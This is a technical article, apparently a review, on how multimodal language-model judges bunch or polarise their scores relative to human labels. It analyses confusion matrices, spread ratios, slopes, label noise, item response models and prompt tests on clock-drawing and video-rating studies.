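Another is to normalise by column without saying so. The top left cell of Gemini's matrix is 61.7% when each row adds up to 100%, and 33% when each column does. Both figures describe the same set of about 395 answers. The first means that Gemini gave a 1 to most of the answers that people scored 1, and the second that people agreed with only a third of Gemini's 1s. Readers can tell how an unlabelled matrix was normalised by adding up one row and one column.

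Choosing a sample by the judge's scores distorts the row percentages, which is a less visible problem. Having people label, say, 100 answers at each judge score covers every score well and keeps the column percentages sound. But if someone sampled Gemini's answers this way, most of the polarisation would disappear, because its share of 1s and 5s in the row for human label 3 would fall from 47.8% to about 28% and its overall score distribution would be flat by construction.

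In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people labelled 168 images, seven for each combination of judge score and experimental condition. Each image then had to be weighted in proportion to the number of images with that combination in the full data. After weighting, the judge's scores averaged 0.067 points below the people's. Without weighting, the estimate of the judge's bias was off by more than 0.38 points in one condition.

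The three matrices pool 14 task categories, so a judge that scored charts harshly and photographs generously could look polarised in the pooled matrix without being polarised on either. LLaVA-Critic's uneven leniency shows that such differences exist. Kumar and colleagues released their judges' score-token probabilities along with the human scores, and *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) reused them to study when to trust a judge. An auditor could use the same files to build a matrix for each category, though the rows for human labels 1 and 2 would contain few items.

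### Matrices and histograms for other judges

The fullest comparison with newer judges comes from medicine. In the Clock Drawing Test, which screens for cognitive impairment, a person draws a clock showing ten past eleven and a rater scores it from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). In *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet score 597 drawings, about 100 at each human score. The judges gave too few 0s and 5s and too many scores in between, especially 1s and 4s.

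GPT-5's errors are mainly in two cells. It gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that people scored 5. These errors are only one point each, so 92% of its scores fall within one point of the human score. The best model that the team trained on labelled drawings reached 91% without the same pull towards the centre. GPT-5's matrix had a similar pattern on a separate set of drawings from Thailand.

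Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 can recognise extreme drawings but avoids extreme scores. The bottom of the scale supports them. GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that people scored 0 and to 2% of those they scored 1, so it can tell the two groups apart but gives too few 0s. The top of the scale doesn't fit their argument as well. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the 100 drawings that people scored 5, and to 26 of the 100 that they scored 4. A judge that only avoided 5s would still give more of them to the better drawings. It seems more likely that GPT-5 fails to see the difference between these two groups, or that the human scores don't reliably separate them.

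The other judges marked good drawings down more than GPT-5 did. Of the 200 drawings that people scored 4 or 5, GPT-5 gave 81% a 4 or 5, compared with 45% for GPT-5.4, 31% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 28% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These three judges scored most good drawings 3 or lower, which probably reflects a good deal of severity as well as a reluctance to use the top score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, on a different task, gave a 5 to more than half of the answers that people scored 4. The two Gemini results come from different models, tasks, scales and prompts, so we can't tell which of these explains the contrast, but a bias found in one Gemini judge on one task clearly can't be assumed to hold for the whole family.

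*Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared the score distributions of two models on a related task, predicting how strongly a particular viewer, described by traits such as age and income, would respond to a short video. The 673 human viewers averaged 3.51 on a scale from 1 to 7. Qwen 3 Omni bunched its predictions near the midpoint, with a standard deviation of 0.82 against 1.43 for people, a spread ratio of 0.57. Gemini 3 Flash mainly scored too low, averaging 2.66, but it ranked the responses better, with a correlation of 0.38 with the human scores against Qwen's 0.24. Each score is an average over 17 questions, and the models were imitating viewers rather than grading, so the result is only suggestive for judges.

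*Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* includes a histogram of the scores, from 1 to 5, that judges gave to video models. Video-LLaVA and LLaMA-VID gave mostly 4s, GPT-4o gave mostly low scores, and InternVL2 and GPT-4o mini spread their scores more evenly. After correcting for chance, Video-LLaVA had close to zero agreement with the debate among language models that the study used in place of human labels, which suggests that its 4s carry little information about the answers.

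Studies of more recent judges often report results in a form that cannot reveal either bias. Cao and colleagues tested 16 video judges, including Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. They fitted each judge's scores to human ratings, which deliberately removes differences in how judges use the scale, and then reported rank correlations. The highest was 0.48, for Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning switched on. In *PhyRubric*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge of physical realism in generated videos whose correlation with human judgments matches that of Gemini 4 Argon, a much newer model. But their benchmark's main measure is the share of videos that score at least 4 on both realism and faithfulness to the caption. A judge could have an excellent correlation and still get that share badly wrong by giving too few 4s and 5s.

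A cut-off at the low end of the scale, which merges rows and columns of the matrix, is more revealing than one at the high end. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026) treats a score of 1 or 2 as unsafe and counts how many of the answers that people rated unsafe a judge also rates unsafe. On 400 cases, judges built on Gemini 3 and GPT-4o caught only 32% and 34% of these unsafe answers. With a reference answer in the prompt, they caught 48% and 70% but also raised more false alarms.

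Merging the first two rows and columns of the MLLM-as-a-Judge matrices in the same way shows that Phi-4 catches 35% of bad answers, LLaVA-Critic 37% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 70%. The percentages for Phi-4 and LLaVA-Critic are nearly the same, although Phi-4 misses bad answers by giving them 4s and LLaVA-Critic misses them by scoring generously. Gemini catches more, but people gave a 3 or more to 55% of the answers it scored 1 or 2.

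## Separating a scoring bias from noise

When people gave an answer a 1, LLaVA-Critic scored it 1.73 points too high on average, Phi-4 1.98 and Gemini 0.89. When people gave a 5, the judges scored it too low, by 0.74, 1.04 and 0.87 points respectively. Kumar and colleagues call this pattern compression towards the middle of the scale, but that description hardly fits Gemini, which gave a 1 or a 5 to 62% of the answers, while people did so for 34%.

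The errors are real, but they mostly reflect how weakly the judges' scores correlate with the human labels. Any judge with a modest correlation will make errors like these, whether it bunches its scores near the middle, pushes them to the extremes or uses each score as often as people do.

### Why a polarised judge seems to compress

At the ends of the scale, errors can only go in one direction. No judge can give less than 1 to an answer that people scored 1, so every mistake on such an answer raises the average. Gemini gave a 5 to 11.3% of these answers, which is four points too high each time. Those scores contribute 0.45 of the 0.89 points by which its average exceeds 1, so about half of Gemini's "compression" at the bottom of the scale comes from these 5s.

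The rest of the pattern follows from the slope. The correlation and the slope both start from the covariance, which measures how far two sets of scores rise and fall together:

- correlation = covariance / (human SD × judge SD)
- slope = covariance / (human SD × human SD)

Here SD is the standard deviation. Dividing the second line by the first gives:

slope = correlation × (judge SD / human SD) = correlation × spread ratio

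This rearranges the earlier correlation formula. The slopes are 0.38 for LLaVA-Critic, 0.26 for Phi-4 and 0.58 for Gemini, all well below 1.

If the judge's average score rises in a straight line with the human label, its average error at each label is:

error = mean shift − (1 − slope) × (label − average label)

The mean shift is the judge's mean score minus the human mean. A slope below 1 pushes scores up for below-average answers and down for above-average ones. Using the benchmark's average label of 3.43, the formula combining these two effects reproduces all fifteen published errors (three judges at five labels) to within 0.2 points.

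Gemini could not avoid the pattern by spreading its scores even more. With a correlation of 0.46, it would need a spread ratio of 2.18 to reach a slope of 1, which means a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The largest possible standard deviation on a 1-to-5 scale is 2, which occurs when a judge gives half the answers a 1 and half a 5.

Sorting the answers by the judge's score reverses the pattern, so that people seem to compress their scores and the judge looks extreme. People gave an average of 2.43 to the answers that Gemini scored 1, and 4.00 to those it scored 5. The same happens with Phi-4 despite its central tendency, with people averaging 2.33 on the answers it scored 1 and 3.80 on those it scored 5. This is regression to the mean. When two measurements are imperfectly related, items that are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other.

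### A simulated judge without a scoring bias

To find out how much inward error would come from noise alone, an auditor can simulate a judge that uses every score as often as people do and correlates with their scores as strongly as the real judge does. One way is to draw two correlated random numbers from a normal distribution for each answer, one for the person and one for the judge. Cutting both sets at the same points turns them into scores, with 11% 1s, 12% 2s and so on. The auditor then adjusts the correlation between the numbers until the scores correlate as strongly as the real ones.

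The table sets the published errors beside the errors expected from such a judge:

| Human label | LLaVA-Critic | Simulated | Phi-4 | Simulated | Gemini | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.73 | +1.46 | +1.98 | +1.71 | +0.89 | +1.32 |
| 2 | +1.21 | +0.90 | +1.13 | +1.03 | +0.43 | +0.82 |
| 3 | +0.79 | +0.22 | +0.34 | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.20 |
| 4 | +0.10 | −0.38 | −0.35 | −0.44 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
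| 5 | −0.74 | −0.89 | −1.04 | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.80 |

Phi-4's errors are almost the same as those of its simulated twin, except at label 1, so these errors alone give little reason to suspect central tendency. LLaVA-Critic scores higher than its twin at every label, which is leniency. Gemini's errors on bad answers are smaller than noise alone would produce, because the wide spread of its scores makes its slope steeper.

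The difference between bunching and polarisation is much clearer in how often the judges use each score. Phi-4 gives a 1 or a 5 to 14% of the answers that people scored 3, compared with 30% for its simulated twin. For Gemini, the figures are 48% and 26%. A cruder simulation, in which the judge sometimes copies the human label and otherwise draws a score at random from the human distribution, gives 24% for Phi-4 and 19% for Gemini. The exact figures depend on the simulation, but Phi-4 uses the end scores less often than either simulation predicts, and Gemini uses them more often.

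The same caution applies to the clock-drawing audit, where Zhang and colleagues interpret one-sided errors at the ends of the scale as evidence of central tendency. The shortage of 0s and 5s among all the scores is better evidence for that bias.

### What label noise adds

So far the human labels have counted as the truth, but each label in this benchmark came from one person. Suppose that a label is the consensus of many people plus that one person's deviation, and that the deviation has nothing to do with the judge. The deviation then increases the variance of the labels without increasing their covariance with the judge's scores. This lowers the slope:

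measured slope = slope against the consensus × reliability

Reliability is the share of the label variance that comes from real differences between items. Nobody can calculate it for MLLM-as-a-Judge, because there is no second label to compare. With an item variance of 1.0 and a rater variance of 0.6, as in the earlier invented example, it would be 1.0 / 1.6 = 0.625. The judges would then look like this:

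| Judge | Slope, single labels | Slope, consensus | Spread ratio, single labels | Spread ratio, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.19 |
| Phi-4 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 1.07 |
| Gemini | 0.58 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 1.60 |

At this reliability, a perfect judge that always returned the consensus would have a measured slope of 0.625. It would seem to score about 0.9 points too high at label 1 and 0.6 too low at label 5. Gemini's error of +0.89 at label 1 would therefore be about the same as a perfect judge's.

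Label noise affects the two biases differently. Gemini's polarisation would look even stronger against the consensus, so noisy labels cannot explain it. Phi-4's scores would still cluster at 4, but their spread would be slightly wider than that of the consensus. Whether that spread is too narrow depends on whether the auditor wants the judge to score like one person or like the average of many.

The most useful comparison is with a second person who scores the same items. That person's scores would also err toward the middle of the scale relative to the first person's labels, and an auditor could check whether the judge's errors are larger. *LLM Judges as Raters* includes this kind of baseline for severity. On a set of English essays, each scored by two trained raters, the raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range. The gap between the harshest and most lenient of eleven language-model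 judges was 15% to 33% of the range, depending on the essay task. Some of that gap comes from picking the two extremes, but it is too large to be ordinary disagreement between raters.

Averaging repeated scores from the same judge can reduce sampling noise, but it does not remove a bias that is present in every run. The same audit found that averaging made scores more stable but not more accurate.

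### When bunching is the best guess

A judge that is unsure about an answer may do well to avoid the ends of the scale. If its mean is right, its average squared error is:

human SD² + judge SD² − 2 × correlation × human SD × judge SD

For a given correlation, this is smallest when:

judge SD = correlation × human SD

At Phi-4's correlation, the standard deviation that minimises squared error is 0.303 × 1.27 = 0.39. Phi-4's actual standard deviation is 1.08, which is narrower than the spread of people's scores but almost three times the ideal. For Gemini, the ideal is about 0.58 and the actual standard deviation is 1.62. A predictor with the ideal spread would also have larger inward errors. At Phi-4's correlation, its slope would be only 0.09, and it would score answers with label 1 about 2.2 points too high.

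Psychologists explain central tendency in people along the same lines. *The Bayesian brain*, a textbook chapter, describes a person who estimates a magnitude, such as the length of a line, from a noisy impression and a prior expectation of what lengths are likely. If both follow normal distributions, the best estimate is a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × impression + (1 − *w*) × prior mean

*w* = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

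The average error is (1 − *w*) × (prior mean − true value). A noisier impression makes *w* smaller and moves the estimate closer to the prior mean. Experiments support this prediction. According to the chapter, Xiang, Graeber and colleagues strengthened the effect by showing people each stimulus for a shorter time (*Confidence and central tendency in perceptual judgment*). Other researchers did so by adding a delay before the judgment.

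The philosopher Igor Douven extended this reasoning to rating scales in 2018. *Pitch accent speakers exhibit speech-to-song transformation accompanied by reduced musicality ratings*, a study of how listeners rate repeated speech, summarises his argument. Choosing an end point usually takes strong evidence, so a rater whose evidence is weak because the item is ambiguous can rationally choose a middle score. The reader can infer from that score that the evidence is only moderate. An apparent reluctance to commit may therefore be an honest report of uncertainty.

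On this view, whether bunching is an error depends on what the scores are for. Some bunching helps if the goal is a small average error, but it misleads anyone who wants to pick out the best and worst answers or estimate how many are excellent. Kumar and colleagues' prompt gave the judges a rubric but did not specify which kind of error to avoid.

Even so, Phi-4 is a poor example of rational caution. If its scores were good estimates under uncertainty, human scores would average about 1 on the answers it scored 1 and about 5 on those it scored 5, but they average 2.33 and 3.80. Its most frequent score also doesn't seem to depend on the items. With reasoning switched off, Phi-4 gave a 4 to 72% of the captions in Polaris, and its scores correlated at only 0.04 with the human labels. At least 47% of those captions have label 1, so a judge with accurate expectations would have defaulted to much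 lower scores. Any score prior Phi-4 relies on therefore did not come from these captions.

The simple Bayesian account doesn't explain Gemini's polarisation either. *The Bayesian brain* describes biases that push judgments away from the prior, such as the size-weight illusion, in which people judge the smaller of two equally heavy objects to be heavier. It reconciles some of these biases with Bayesian inference by adding assumptions about how the brain encodes magnitudes. Gemini's scores don't show whether similar assumptions would fit a language model.

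### Which measures to report

Six measures cover most of what an auditor needs. In the formulas, *h* stands for the human labels and *j* for the judge's scores.

| Measure | Formula | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | mean(*j*) − mean(*h*) | Severity or leniency |
| Spread ratio | SD(*j*) / SD(*h*) | Narrow spread (below 1) or wide spread (above 1) |
| Excess end scores | share of 1s and 5s in *j* − share in *h* | Avoidance or overuse of the ends |
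| Earth mover's distance | for each score from 1 to 4, the absolute difference between the judge's and the people's share of scores at or below it, added up | Any difference between the overall score distributions |
| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 1 − mean((*j* − *h*)²) / (SD(*j*)² + SD(*h*)² + mean shift²) | Overall agreement, with noise and bias mixed together |
| Slope | covariance(*h*, *j*) / SD(*h*)² | How strongly the scores respond to the human labels |

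The earth mover's distance is the average number of points by which the judge's scores would have to move to give the human distribution. These are the results for the three judges:

| Measure | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | +0.38 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| Spread ratio | 0.94 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| Excess end scores (percentage points) | +7.4 | −13.8 | +27.5 |
| Earth mover's distance | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
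| Quadratic-weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Slope | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Shuffling the judge's scores among the answers would not change the first four measures, so a weak correlation cannot be mistaken for a scoring bias in them, as it can in the signed errors. But these measures do not show whether the judge gave its scores to the right answers, so the list also includes the slope.

The earth mover's distance is most useful alongside the mean shift. It is never smaller than the size of the mean shift, and the two are equal when all the movement is in one direction. For LLaVA-Critic both are 0.38, so its score distribution differs from the human one only by an upward shift. Gemini has almost no mean shift but a distance of 0.41, so its upward and downward movements nearly cancel. The distance does not show whether a judge bunches its scores in the middle or polarises them, so the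 auditor still needs the spread ratio and the separate shares of 1s and 5s.

Quadratic-weighted kappa, a popular measure of agreement for graded scores, is nearly blind to these biases. When the mean shift is zero:

kappa = correlation × 2*s* / (1 + *s*²)

Here *s* is the spread ratio. For Gemini's ratio of 1.27, the factor multiplying the correlation is 0.97, so its exaggerated spread lowers its kappa by only 3%. If a paper reports only kappa, readers cannot detect either central tendency or polarisation.

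A wide spread of scores can come from noise. Gemini's scores correlate with the human labels at 0.46, so the two share only about a fifth of their variance (0.46² ≈ 0.21). A judge that often misread images and then gave extreme scores would look just as polarised as one that read them correctly but avoided the middle of the scale. The six measures show that Gemini overuses the ends of the scale, but they do not distinguish between these two causes.

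Every measure also needs an interval. To calculate one by bootstrap, an auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the items, with replacement, and keeps each human label together with its judge score. After recalculating all six measures on, say, 2,000 such samples, the auditor takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. A large-sample approximation, which should come close to a bootstrap, gives these intervals for the spread ratio:

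| Judge | 5,716 answers | 200 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.82 to 0.86 | 0.74 to 0.95 |
| Gemini | 1.25 to 1.29 | 1.16 to 1.38 |

Two hundred answers would be enough to show that Phi-4's scores have a narrower spread than these labels and Gemini's a wider one. An auditor could still easily miss a smaller bias like that of LLaVA-Critic, whose ratio is 0.94.

Auditors who compare many judges or task categories will find some large differences by chance. *LLM Judges as Raters* guards against this with a permutation test, which shuffles the data to estimate how large the biggest difference would be if there were no real effect. The audit looked for pairs of judges that would swap places on a leaderboard after a correction for severity. The largest reversal among 66 pairs was 0.029, below the test's threshold of 0.107, so the audit reported no reversals. The same precaution makes sense for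 anyone who calculates spread ratios for 14 task categories and reports the most extreme one.

### What models of raters add

The spread ratio treats the steps between scores as equal and does not separate a rater's habits from real differences between items. *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models* simulates people who favour the ends of a scale and finds that this habit distorts the means and standard deviations of ratings. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, is designed to estimate each item's quality and each rater's habits together.

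A common version is the many-facet Rasch model. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of text summaries on several dimensions of quality. For two neighbouring scores, *c* and *c* + 1:

log [P(*c* + 1) / P(*c*)] = item quality − rater severity − dimension severity − threshold *c*

A threshold is the difficulty of moving up from one score to the next. In this version of the model, all raters share the same thresholds and differ only in severity, so it cannot represent central tendency or polarisation. It would give Phi-4 and Gemini similar severity estimates because their means are close.

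Giving each rater separate thresholds solves this problem. Suppose a rater who is neither severe nor lenient scores an item of average quality. If the rater's four thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3, the model predicts the scores 1 to 5 with probabilities of 1%, 21%, 56%, 21% and 1%. The wide gaps between thresholds keep the scores near the middle. If the thresholds are instead in reverse order, at 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6, the probabilities are 28%, 15%, 13%, 15% and 28%. This rater gives the extreme scores more often than the middle ones, as Gemini tends to do.

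Separate thresholds describe how a rater uses the scale, but raters also differ in consistency. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), "extended" models add response styles yet still assume that every rater is equally consistent, while "generalized" ones relax most of these assumptions. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a formula that keeps scale use and consistency apart:

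P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* × (quality − *b*ₖ)))

The discrimination *a* is high when the score depends closely on quality and low when the score is noisy. The thresholds *b*ₖ are the points on the quality scale where the judge moves from one score to the next. A noisy judge and a judge that uses the scale in a biased way can therefore have different estimates of *a* and *b*ₖ even when their signed errors look alike.

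Researchers disagree about whether to add such parameters. *Rating the Raters* (2026), an analysis of hate-speech ratings, follows the Rasch tradition of treating poor fit as information about the items or raters rather than a reason to change the model. The choice makes little practical difference to an auditor, since a judge that fits badly needs a closer look under either approach.

A more serious limit is that these models infer an item's quality from the ratings themselves. If the only raters are ten judges that all favour 4, the ratings contain no independent evidence that 4 is too common. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fits separate models to human and language-model ratings, so each has its own zero point and their severity estimates cannot be compared directly. *LLM Judges as Raters* avoids this by using the human scores to fix the zero point for all its judges.

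The largest application to vision-language judges concerns audio description, the narration that makes videos accessible to blind viewers. In *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control*, Do, Barajas and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models and 25 people to rate 30 descriptions of ten videos from 1 to 5 on six dimensions, including accuracy and timing. Four of the people had experience in accessibility work and 21 were novices. Three experts supplied the reference scores. The team fitted an item response model that places raters and descriptions on one scale. The higher a rater is above a description on this scale, the more likely the rater is to agree with the experts about it.

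People agreed with the experts slightly more than the models did on most dimensions, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. The analysis also produced fit statistics, which show how erratic a rater's scores are compared with what the statistical model predicts. A single correlation would not separate a rater who is slightly wrong everywhere from one who is usually right and occasionally far off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were unusually erratic on several dimensions, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 mostly stayed within the normal range.

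However, this design cannot detect central tendency because of how the team coded the ratings. A rating earned 2 points if it matched the experts, 1 if it was one step away and 0 if it was further off. When the experts gave a 3, a 2 and a 4 both earned 1 point, so the coding lost the direction of the error. The coding also rewards caution. If it were applied to the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, Phi-4 would average 1.10 points, LLaVA-Critic 1.07 and Gemini 1.02. The imaginary judge that gives every answer a 4 would average 1.08, more than LLaVA-Critic or Gemini.

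Do and colleagues note that a rater may agree closely with the experts through expertise or by hedging towards the middle of the scale. This leaves their best results open to doubt. Among seven models with published scores on a general video benchmark, GPT-4o mini scored lowest but was the best rater of audio descriptions. It may have recognised quality well or just given scores near the middle.

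The original ratings could help to settle this. A statistical model with separate thresholds for each rater would show which of the 19 models avoid the ends of the scale. The 25 people's ratings would provide a baseline for how much avoidance is normal. With only 30 ratings per rater on each dimension, the thresholds for rarely used scores would be imprecise, so the analysis would probably have to pool the dimensions or include more videos.

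## Testing whether the prompt causes the bias

A vague rubric or a badly chosen example might lead a judge to bunch its scores together or push them to the ends of the scale. An auditor can easily test this by changing part of the prompt, having the same judge score the same items again and comparing the two sets of scores. Zhang and colleagues did this twice with GPT-5 in their audit of clock drawings. The model's central-tendency bias persisted after both changes, and they conclude that it is intrinsic to the model rather than an artefact of the prompt. But each change altered several parts of the prompt at once, and other parts stayed the same, so the prompt may still be responsible for some of the bias.

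### GPT-5 and the clock drawings

The test drawings came from the National Health and Aging Trends Study (NHATS), a US survey of people aged 65 and over. GPT-5 gave a 1 to most drawings that human raters scored 0, and a 4 to most that they scored 5. If its errors on the middle scores roughly cancel out, its spread ratio is about 0.85. That is close to Phi-4's 0.84 on MLLM-as-a-Judge, although Phi-4's scores cluster on one value and GPT-5's on two.

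The prompt instructed GPT-5 to act as a neuropsychology expert, apply the NHATS criteria and return only the score. It described each score in a few words, from "not recognizable as a clock" (0) through "reasonably accurate" (4) to "accurate depiction" (5).

These are the results for the original prompt and the two variants:

| Prompt | Exact matches at human score 0 | Exact matches at human score 5 | Within one point | Mean absolute error |
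|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35% | 22% | 92% | 0.67 |
| With 30 scored examples | 41% | 52% | 94% | 0.56 |
| Without clinical wording | 37% | 5% | 87% | 0.82 |

### Adding thirty scored examples

Without examples of drawings that people scored 0 or 5, a judge might give less extreme scores. To test this, Zhang and colleagues placed 30 scored drawings, five for each score, before the drawing that GPT-5 had to rate.

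With examples, GPT-5 matched 30 more of the 100 fives but only six more of the 97 zeros, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. It still gave nearly half the fives and almost 60% of the zeros a score nearer the middle. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet also still erred toward the middle when given examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that examples weaken the bias without removing it.

However, a perfect match is too strict a target, because a second human rater would also have given some of the fives a 4. Without knowing how often human raters disagree, nobody can tell how much of the remaining gap is bias.

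The examples also showed GPT-5 how these raters distinguish a 4 from a 5, and they included each of the six scores equally often. The test set happened to have the same even distribution, so GPT-5 could have improved by spreading its scores more evenly, without getting better at judging the drawings.

Human scores for real clock drawings are unevenly distributed. In *Using Deep Learning Neural Networks to Improve Dementia Detection*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2024) sorted about 25,000 NHATS drawings by human score. Fewer than 1% had a 0, while 37% had a 4 and 28% a 5. With this mix and the original prompt, GPT-5 would give a 5 to about 16% of drawings, assuming that it rarely gives one to a drawing that people scored 3 or lower. Giving too few 5s would therefore affect far more people than giving too few 0s, although a missed 0 is clinically more serious. Thirty examples spread evenly across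 the scores might also lead the judge to give too many 0s and 1s in such a sample.

### Removing the clinical wording

Some models become overcautious when a request sounds medical. Zhang and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompt as a general image-rating task, keeping the scale and score descriptions. GPT-5 got worse, so they concluded that clinical wording helps the judge and does not cause its central tendency.

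Besides changing the clinical vocabulary, the rewritten prompt gave GPT-5 the role of an expert in image quality, removed the reference to the NHATS criteria, and added an instruction to judge how accurately the drawing showed a clock set to 11:10. The final request still labelled the picture a "Clock Drawing Test image", so GPT-5 could still recognise the clinical task.

The new instruction may have made GPT-5 stricter about the position of the hands, and the results fit severity at least as well as stronger central tendency. Exact matches fell from 22 to 5 at the top of the scale but rose from 34 to 36 at the bottom. Stronger central tendency should have reduced matches at both ends. The total error over all 597 drawings also grew by about 90 points, far more than the 17 points that would be added if each lost match at 5 had become a 4. Comparing GPT-5's mean score under the two prompts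 would show how much of the change was a downward shift.

### Caution or an unfamiliar standard?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the missing 5s to caution, but GPT-5 gave slightly more 5s to the fours than to the fives. If we used its scores to separate the fives from the fours, we would classify 96 of these 200 drawings correctly (22 fives and 74 fours), or 48%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

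The drawings do contain some information that separates a 4 from a 5. In *Attentive pairwise interaction network for AI-assisted clock drawing test assessment* (2023), Raksasat, Teerapittayanon and colleagues trained neural networks to tell the two apart in Thai drawings, and the networks were right about 80% of the time. The researchers describe this distinction as much harder than the one between a 3 and a 4.

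GPT-5 may have lacked the standard the NHATS raters used to separate "reasonably accurate" clocks from "accurate" ones, because those words do not define the boundary. According to Hu and colleagues, the raters were lay people who attended a two-hour training session and practised on 219 clocks. The survey then kept those who agreed best with two neuropsychology fellows. GPT-5 had only six short phrases, and the large gain from the examples at the top of the scale is what one would expect if it lacked the raters' standard. That gain shows closer agreement with the standard only if GPT-5 did not also start giving many more 5s to clocks the raters had scored 4.

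Central tendency still reasonably describes GPT-5's scoring at the bottom of the scale, because GPT-5 can partly tell zeros from ones but gives too few 0s. Some of the human zeros may be wrong, however. Even the two neuropsychology fellows did not agree perfectly (weighted kappa 0.81). Hu and colleagues' data contain almost four ones for every zero. If raters mistakenly gave a 0 to 5% of the drawings that deserved a 1, those drawings would make up nearly a fifth of the zeros, and GPT-5 would be right to score them higher.

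### The comparison with trained vision models

Zhang and colleagues also trained several vision models on NHATS drawings. The best was a vision transformer, a neural network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. Its mean absolute error was 0.52, compared with 0.67 for GPT-5. Its scores were not pulled towards the middle as GPT-5's were, so noisy labels probably don't make that bias unavoidable.

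But GPT-5's slope was only 0.049 lower than the vision transformer's, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.096. Over the whole scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5's average score rose by about a quarter of a point less.

Inward errors made up 34.0% of GPT-5's scores and 25.6% of the vision transformer's. About 140 of GPT-5's roughly 200 inward errors were on drawings that people scored 0 or 5, where any error must be inward. GPT-5's higher rate therefore partly reflects that it matched fewer of the human scores of 0 and 5 than the vision transformer did.

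The vision transformer also had two advantages unrelated to any reluctance to use extreme scores. It learned from tens of thousands of drawings scored by the same raters, so it could learn their standard. Some of the reference scores may also have come from a similar model. Hu and colleagues report that a vision transformer has done much of the scoring for NHATS since the survey's twelfth round, in 2022, and Zhang and colleagues used drawings from rounds 1 to 13. Probably less than a quarter of their drawings come from rounds 12 and 13, but an audit of machine judges should exclude them.

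However, a better-trained vision model might have shown a wider gap. Zhang and colleagues flipped some training images horizontally to add variety, which Raksasat and colleagues avoided because a mirrored clock is no longer a correct clock.

### The Thai drawings

Zhang and colleagues found the same errors toward the middle of the scale when GPT-5 scored 386 drawings from the Thai collection. The human scores for these drawings should be less noisy, because Raksasat and colleagues took the majority vote of three experienced neuropsychologists or neurologists.

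The replication mainly tests the top of the scale. Only about 3% of the 3,108 drawings in the full collection have a score of 3 or lower. If the 386 drawings have the same mix, about a dozen score that low. In that case, most of the evidence again comes from drawings scored 4 or 5, where a judge that can't tell the two scores apart makes the same errors as a cautious one.

The Thai experts also used different score descriptions from those in GPT-5's prompt. For the experts, a 3 meant that the clock showed the wrong time and a 4 meant that it had minor visuospatial faults. The prompt described a 3 as "mildly distorted" and a 4 as "reasonably accurate". An auditor could rerun GPT-5 on the Thai drawings with the experts' descriptions, keeping the rest of the prompt the same.

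### Examples and reasoning in the video study

In their video study, Shrestha and colleagues had Qwen 3 Omni and Gemini 3 Flash predict how a particular viewer would rate a short video on qualities such as "exciting" and "novel". They tested adding examples and step-by-step reasoning to the prompt. With the basic prompt, Qwen's ratings clustered near the midpoint, while Gemini's were mainly too low.

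For one variant they added three example videos, each with one viewer's profile and ratings. For another they asked the model to summarise the video, explain how the viewer would react, explain how that reaction translates into ratings, and only then give the ratings. Both variants reduced the bunching without removing it, but their other effects differed:

| | Qwen: agreement | Qwen: mean absolute error | Gemini: agreement | Gemini: mean absolute error |
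|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.14 | 1.12 | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| Three examples | 0.19 | 1.12 | 0.23 | 1.17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.14 | 1.31 | 0.07 | 1.41 |

Agreement here is an intraclass correlation, which falls when a model ranks the ratings wrongly or shifts them all up or down. Agreement between two people with similar profiles who watched the same video was 0.29.

Asking the models to reason step by step brought the spread of their ratings closer to that of human ratings but made the ratings less accurate. It lowered both models' ratings, and Gemini's were already too low. A wider spread is therefore not enough to show that a prompt has improved a judge. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps makes a model simulating a viewer respond analytically, while real viewers respond quickly and by feeling. If so, the same instruction might do less harm when a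 model judges quality, because that task requires analysis.

In another test, the only change was to reverse the ends of the rating scales, so that "emotional" to "unemotional" became "unemotional" to "emotional". Gemini's ratings remained too low, so its low mean does not come from a simple preference for one end of the printed scale.

### Predicting a person's rating is a different task

Bunched scores need a different interpretation when the task is to predict one person's rating. A judge of quality tries to estimate what most raters would agree on and treats the differences between raters as noise. In the video study, the model also has to predict those differences, and it has little information to do so. When Shrestha and colleagues added viewers' profiles to a statistical model that already had data on the videos, that model explained only 2.6 percentage points more of the variance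 in ratings.

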